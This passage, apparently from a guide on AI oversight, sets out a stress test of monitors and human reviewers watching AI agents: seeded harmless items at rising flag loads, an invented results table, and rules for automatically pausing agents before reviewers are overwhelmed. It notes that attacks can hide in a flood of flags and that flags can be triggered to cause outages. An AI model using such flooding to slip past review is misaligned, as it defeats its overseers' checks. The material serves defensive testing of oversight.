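2. Send harmless items through the pipeline at one, two, four and eight times the normal load. Include items that the monitors are likely to flag, since ordinary traffic would put too little strain on the later stages.
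3. Insert the same number of seeded items at each step, before the first monitor. Use a few hundred if possible.
4. Record how many seeded items each stage misses, how long items wait and what the system does with those that nobody checks in time.
5. At each step, send a severe test alert and time how long it takes until a test agent actually stops.
6. Repeat the test at night, when fewer people are on duty.

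Seeded items must be harmless even if someone approves them. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. If the number of seeded items stays constant, they become a smaller share of all items as the load grows, as a real attack does in a flood.

Suppose the test gives these invented results for a human team that normally receives 40 flags an hour.

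| Flags per hour | Seeded items that reviewers open in time | Share of those they recognize | Share they catch overall | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | 88% | 88% | 15 minutes |
| 160 | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2 hours |
| 320 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 8 hours |

If the owner requires reviewers to catch at least 85% of the seeded items and to open every item within 30 minutes, the team passes at 80 flags an hour and fails at 160. The owner could test 120 next. Until then, 80 is the highest load the team has been shown to handle.

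The pause has to start before the load reaches that limit. If flags can double every ten minutes and agents take five minutes to stop, the load can grow by about 40% before they stop, so the system should start pausing agents at about 57 flags an hour. It should do so automatically, because an overloaded team is in a poor position to judge its own load.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) suggests pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds reviewers' capacity. But if a surge in flags pauses agents across the whole company, an attacker can cause an outage by triggering enough flags. The system should first pause the agents or accounts that use far more than their share of review time, and pause others only if that is not enough. After the surge, staff should restart the agents in small groups, because restarting them all at once could overload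 the queue again.
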